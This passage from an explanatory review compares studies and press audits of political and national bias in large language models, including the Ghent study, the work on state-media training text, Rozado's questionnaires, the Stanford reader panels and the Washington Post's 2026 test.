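| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China and all three Western models moved away from it, so six of the seven shifted in the direction associated with their maker's country or region. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance one time in eight (p = 0.125), though a test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. GLM's base version behaved so differently from the others that it may already have been trained on some post-training data.

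This is the most direct evidence that the ideology comes from the creators, since companies shape their models' behaviour in post-training. It also counts against Buyl's guess about pro-China leanings, at least for Qwen. But Bladon and Bent can't tell whether any company intended a national preference or produced one by accident while training for something else, such as helpfulness. A base model may also have preferences that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal.

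The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the scenarios excluded Hong Kong, Taiwan and Tiananmen. The Ghent team found some of its sharpest contrasts on Hong Kong. When Qwen had to explain its reasoning before answering, its preference for China shrank from +2.91 to +0.84, and it picked China barely more often than the other country.

Here Qwen favoured China far more than Baichuan did, in both Chinese and English. This is hard to reconcile with the Ghent study, in which a larger version of Qwen appeared to be the internationally oriented Chinese model. Size may explain some of the difference, but a model's apparent ideology may also depend on whether it is describing people or judging disputes.

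### The influence of training text

The training text also matters, although Bladon and Bent's title suggests otherwise. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched an open collection of web text for passages that overlapped heavily with news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found such passages in more than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection's Chinese part. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would leave most of the material in place.

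The researchers then trained Meta's Llama 2, which had been trained on relatively little Chinese, further on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese texts had a similar but weaker effect. These effects persisted even though the team put each version through ordinary English post-training before testing it.

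In a further study, Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Commercial models prompted in a country's language portrayed its government more favourably where the government had more control over the media. This is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their studies, taken alone, has other possible explanations. Together, the studies support Buyl's guess about training text, particularly for American models prompted in Chinese, which can reproduce a government's view of itself even if their makers don't share it.

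### Language compared with maker

Amayuelas and colleagues compared the influence of language and maker in a single experiment. They tested 11 models from nine companies in five countries, using 16 languages and 14 topics ranging from immigration to public transport. For every language and topic, each model wrote ten texts for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones, about 74,000 in total. A simple classifier then measured where the neutral texts fell between the model's own arguments for and against.

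Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in these neutral positions, about five times the model's 12%, and topic accounted for the other 26%. Most of the total variation was between texts that shared the same language, topic and model, so language explained only about 7.4% of the total and the model about 1.4%. The effect of language also depended on the topic, so no language was uniformly more conservative than another. The pattern was similar across companies, and the average of ten models predicted the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61.

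These results limit the claim that the ideology comes from the creators, because some of what looks like the outlook of Russian companies may come from prompting in Russian. But they don't refute it, since the experiment compares each model's neutral texts only with that model's own arguments for and against. If a company's model leaned left in all three, its neutral texts could still fall in the middle. The panel also included no models from Russian or Arab companies. And language can't explain the contrast between Gemini and Grok, because the Ghent team measured that contrast only in English.

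All 11 models received the same translated phrases, so an odd translation could have pushed them in the same direction. As a partial check, the researchers measured how far the neutral position moved when they swapped near-synonyms within a language. It moved by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for a change of language and 0.085 for a change of model. Translation would have to matter considerably more than the choice of synonym to explain the whole language effect.

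### How models judge world leaders

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about the leaders of 197 countries in English and Mandarin. They adapted 39 questions from opinion surveys, such as whether the model approved of a leader's handling of the economy. The models generally favoured democratic leaders in English, but were significantly more favourable to authoritarian leaders in Mandarin than in English.

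The Ghent team had avoided direct questions of this kind, so the agreement between the two studies suggests that the language effect doesn't depend on self-rated descriptions. Five of the eight models were American. A maker's nationality can't explain why the same model answers differently in Mandarin, although the model's post-training might work less well in that language.

Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reported that the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, found leading chatbots far more willing to criticise democratic leaders than authoritarian ones. This is compatible with the Ghent result, though it seems to point the other way, because a model can give an autocrat a low score when it has to choose a number, yet avoid criticising him in a written answer. The Ghent scores could miss such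 avoidance when the model refuses to answer.

If a chatbot made in a democracy is reluctant to criticise autocrats, its reluctance is unlikely to reflect its makers' politics. Euronews raised the fear that chatbots are spreading state censorship across borders, which would make foreign governments a more important influence than the makers. Commercial or legal caution could also make a chatbot reluctant.

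### Grok and its rivals

If "creators" includes a company's owner, Grok is an obvious test. *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite "anti-woke" branding* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Manny Rayner of the University of South Australia asked Grok-4 and four rival models to assess ten polarising statements. All five models reached the same verdict on nine of them, disagreeing only on how quickly life is likely to arise on Earth-like planets. Grok affirmed that human emissions cause global warming and that Donald Trump is a "chronic liar", which Rayner said did not agree well with Musk's messaging.

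Rayner had told the models to act as evidence-focused assistants, and most of the statements were about matters of fact. Two models can give the same answers about the climate and still differ in how favorably they describe environmentalists. The Ghent team also tested a much older version of Grok. Rayner's result weakens the idea that a model simply repeats its owner's opinions, but it doesn't rule out the differences that the Ghent team found.

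Dolan also cites Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart, who argues that training models to be honest, harmless and fair pushes them towards progressive positions whichever company does it. Results from Amayuelas and colleagues are consistent with this argument. They had another model compare matching texts for and against a position, and it judged 14.5% of the pairs to be uneven, most often on gender, immigration and climate change. All 11 models gave more help to the side in favour. If Hagendorff is right, the creators' influence comes partly from methods that the whole industry shares.

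Companies can still steer their own models. xAI has acknowledged that a change to Grok's software pushed the chatbot towards a specific political topic, as Waight and colleagues note.

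## How the study compares with other audits of political bias

Most audits of political bias in chatbots compare the models with an external reference, such as the midpoint of a questionnaire, the judgement of American readers or the positions of Danish parties. The Ghent team compared the models only with one another. Audits also use different tasks, and the same model can look partisan on one and balanced on another.

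### Questionnaires

For *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 24 chatbots 11 political-orientation tests ten times each between December 2023 and January 2024, for a total of 2,640 tests. On the Political Compass Test, whose two scales run from −10 to 10, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic scale (left of centre) and −4.19 on the social scale (on the libertarian side). Most of the other tests also placed them left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classed most of them as centrist, so the results depend partly on which test is used.

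Rozado's prompts pushed each model to pick one of the allowed options, and his software asked again up to ten times when a reply was unusable. About a third of GPT-4's replies were unusable, mostly because they stated that the model had no political preferences.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined how forcing models to choose an answer affects the results. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements and no neutral option. When the researchers stopped insisting on a choice, three of the four OpenAI models they tested never picked an option, and even the model that picked most often, out of ten, failed to do so about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of the unusable answers and found that 63% gave arguments for both sides. Such answers count as no answer on a questionnaire, but the Washington Post later counted them as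 balanced.

Small changes in wording also moved the scores. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale when the prompt asked how it "perceives" the statements, but −3.2 and −4.4 when the prompt told it to "state" its opinion. Those two results are further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were on the same chart in 2020. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and a model from Mistral for free text, such as a blog post. On about one statement in three, the models switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing, and most of the changes on economic questions were towards the right.

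This undermines the exact scores more than the general direction. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten multiple-choice wordings. Rozado had picked his wordings at random from a pool, so no single phrase could skew his averages. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 11 paraphrases of every statement in 14 languages and found that larger models still moved consistently towards the libertarian left.

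Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to make "local" claims about a particular kind of use instead of general ones about a model's values. The Ghent team cited their work to explain why it preferred descriptions to questionnaires, but the title of its own paper is a general claim about large language models.

Questionnaires remain popular because they are easy to repeat. In 2025, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, reused Rozado's prompt wording for *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* They gave seven chatbots two quizzes to see whether they had moved right since Trump's return to office. Mostly they had not. Grok had moved right on the Political Compass Test, but it still came out as an "establishment liberal" on a quiz from the Pew Research Center. Arya, which the social media company Gab built to be conservative, came out furthest right, though its answers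 changed between repetitions on 42.5% of the questions. Gemini refused to answer any questions.

### Free text and human readers

Rozado went beyond questionnaires in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, where he combined four methods to assess 20 chatbots. One was a set of three political orientation tests, and another was rating texts about public figures. He also had the models write policy recommendations on 27 topics and used GPT-4o-mini to class the recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The fourth method compared how often the models' texts used two-word phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, such as "gun violence", and of Republicans, such as "religious freedom". All four methods placed the chatbots as a group left of centre.

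Rozado concedes that the Democrats' phrases may simply be more common in everyday English. He tried the method on a million news articles, and the results correlated strongly (0.80) with independent ratings of the outlets' bias. That supports using the method to rank texts by bias, but it doesn't show what score a neutral text would get.

His chatbot-written texts about 290 public figures come closest to the Ghent design. The chatbots generally wrote more warmly about people left of centre than about those right of centre. Unlike the Ghent scores, this result indicates a political direction, but only if a neutral writer would be equally warm about both groups. If one side's politicians on the list had been involved in more scandals, accurate descriptions of them would be less warm.

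Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth used human readers instead of software to judge political bias (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). They put 30 political questions, on topics such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans then compared the anonymised answers in pairs, making 180,126 judgements (Polarization Research Lab, 2025, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*).

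On 18 of the 30 questions, readers perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, so Republican sensitivity alone doesn't explain the result. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and those of Musk's xAI had the second strongest. Google's had the weakest, with an average statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

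The researchers also found that a simple instruction to be neutral made answers seem less slanted. Any audit of this kind therefore measures a default that a company can easily change. Hall told Harrison that judging neutrality by people's perceptions also has a weakness, because an answer that people consider neutral may be factually wrong.

### Voting advice

In February and March 2026, a Danish team led by Stephanie Brandl had several leading models fill in candidate tests, the questionnaires that Danish media use to match voters with politicians. The University of Copenhagen reported that the answers placed all the models in the centre or to the left of it, close to parties such as the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative.

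The team then created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the free-market right. Some models never named the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice.

A simple preference for the left would not produce that list. The models' positions on the questionnaire poorly predicted the advice they gave, so an audit that used only the questionnaire would have missed the error that matters most to a voter. Brandl pointed out that most chatbots are trained mainly on English-language sources, so some of the uneven advice may come from too little training material on Danish politics.

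Chen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, also use a standard from real politics. They have models predict votes and compare the predictions with how parliaments voted. Standards like these are less arbitrary than an online quiz, but researchers have to build a new one for every country.

### The Washington Post's test

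In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models and checked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 presented only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Gab's Arya in 50%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and presented both sides in the other 93%. Arya had been the most conservative chatbot in Brookings's quizzes, so either the model had changed or its conservatism showed mainly when it had to choose from a list of answers.

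The Post had told the models to write at most 30 words at a ninth-grade level, which left little room for a second point of view. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic repeated the test on two of the models. With the Post's instructions, the critic got similar results. The critic then removed the word limit, and then all of the instructions. Finally, the critic kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excluded, for example, the question of whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, for which the Post had treated "yes" as the right-leaning answer.

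| Answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

Much of the one-sidedness came from the test, but some lean to the left remained. The critic had newer models rescore the answers for emphasis as well as coverage. They found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. GPT-5.5 usually mentioned both sides but still favoured one. The newer models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products they were scoring, though one of them matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels.

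OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias, a far lower figure than the Post's. But OpenAI's figure covers everything people use ChatGPT for, most of which presumably has nothing to do with politics, while the Post asked only about politics. OpenAI also applied its own definition of bias to earlier models. The two figures therefore hardly conflict, and neither can be used to check the other.

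### Why Gemini changes places

Gemini was the most progressive American model in the Ghent study but the most balanced one in the Post's test. The other audits disagree in the same way.

| Audit | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghent study (data from late 2024) | Most progressive US model | GPT-4o resembles Grok | Opposite end from Gemini |
| Rozado's combined ranking (2025) | Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro most biased of 20 | GPT-4o fourth most biased | Grok second least biased |
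| Stanford study (2025) | Least slanted | Most slanted | Second most slanted |
| Washington Post (2026), left-only answers | 7% | 80% | 40% |

One explanation is that the companies changed their models. The Ghent team tested GPT-4o and an experimental version of Gemini from November 2024, and the Post tested their successors a year and a half later. Google seems to have made Gemini more guarded about politics over time. In Rozado's 2024 study, fewer than 1% of one Gemini model's replies to the questionnaires were unusable, while in 2025 Gemini refused every question from Brookings. The comparison is imperfect, because Rozado used a developer interface and Brookings used the free chatbot, which may have extra restrictions. But a single update can greatly change how often a model refuses. Brookings found that Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered the quizzes, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused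 much more often.

Newer models can't fully explain why the studies' results differ, though. The Stanford results came out in May 2025, only five months after the Ghent team finished collecting its data, and in them Google's models were already the least slanted.

The type of task fits the split better. The Stanford team and the Post both asked openly about disputes such as the death penalty, and a company can train its model to recognise such questions and set out both sides. "Tell me about Edward Snowden" isn't openly about a dispute, and neither is a request to discuss how the United States could refine its housing policy, the kind of prompt Rozado used for his policy recommendations. Gemini's answers may be more careful when a question is plainly political. The fit isn't perfect, because Rozado's ranking also includes three orientation tests with directly political questions.

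The audits also measure different things. The Post measured how often a model left out one side, so a chatbot that always listed both sides but always concluded in favour of the left would get a perfect score. The Ghent ratings reflect how warmly a model describes people, and a model can be fair about tax policy while describing environmental activists with admiration.

The Ghent team's use of relative positions can't explain the conflict on its own. Subtracting a lean that all the models share moves them all by the same amount, so it can't change the order of Gemini and ChatGPT. The reversal has to come from the models, the tasks or the difference between measuring balance and measuring position. Researchers could find out how much of the reversal comes from the models by running the Ghent prompts on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

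Rozado's ranking also makes it harder to explain these positions by company, because Google made both the most and the least biased of his 20 chatbots. The least biased, Gemma 1.1 2b, is a very small model, and its low bias score may only reflect less consistent writing.

### Relative and absolute positions

A general lean to the left is compatible with the Ghent map because the map shows the models' relative positions, and centring removes any lean they share. The Political Compass Test would class a model that scores −2 on its economic scale as left-wing, but a map of relative positions would put that model on the conservative side if the average score were −3.69, as it was in Rozado's 2024 study. Similarly, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test, but it still gave more left-only answers than right-only ones.

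The "conservative" end of the Ghent map is therefore conservative only in comparison with other chatbots. Rozado's combined ranking is relative too, because he standardised each model's scores against the average before combining them. His evidence that chatbots lean left comes from the four separate methods, not the ranking.

The Ghent study is broader than the other audits. Rozado, the Stanford team and the Post worked mainly with American politics, and the Danish team with Danish parties. Buyl and colleagues compared how models from eight countries assess people from around the world, in several languages. This breadth matters because American political categories often don't fit other countries. The Decoder lists GPT-5.5's support for single-payer healthcare among its left-leaning answers, but in many other countries conservatives accept public health insurance too.

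An audit based on American political questions can miss how models differ on Chinese politics. In the Post's test, which asked about American taxes and the death penalty, DeepSeek was nearly as left-leaning as ChatGPT. The Ghent study compared Chinese models, including an earlier DeepSeek model, with American ones and found that the two groups differed sharply over Hong Kong's opposition and Chinese human rights activists.

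The Ghent design can't show whether a chatbot presents both sides of a policy debate, gives sound voting advice or strikes its readers as partisan. It also can't show whether the whole panel leans one way, and using the uncentred ratings wouldn't solve this. A high rating for someone who rescued children from the Nazis reflects what he did, so the middle of the rating scale isn't a political centre. Finding one would require an outside standard, such as ratings of the same descriptions by people in several countries, much as the Stanford team had Americans judge answers about policy.
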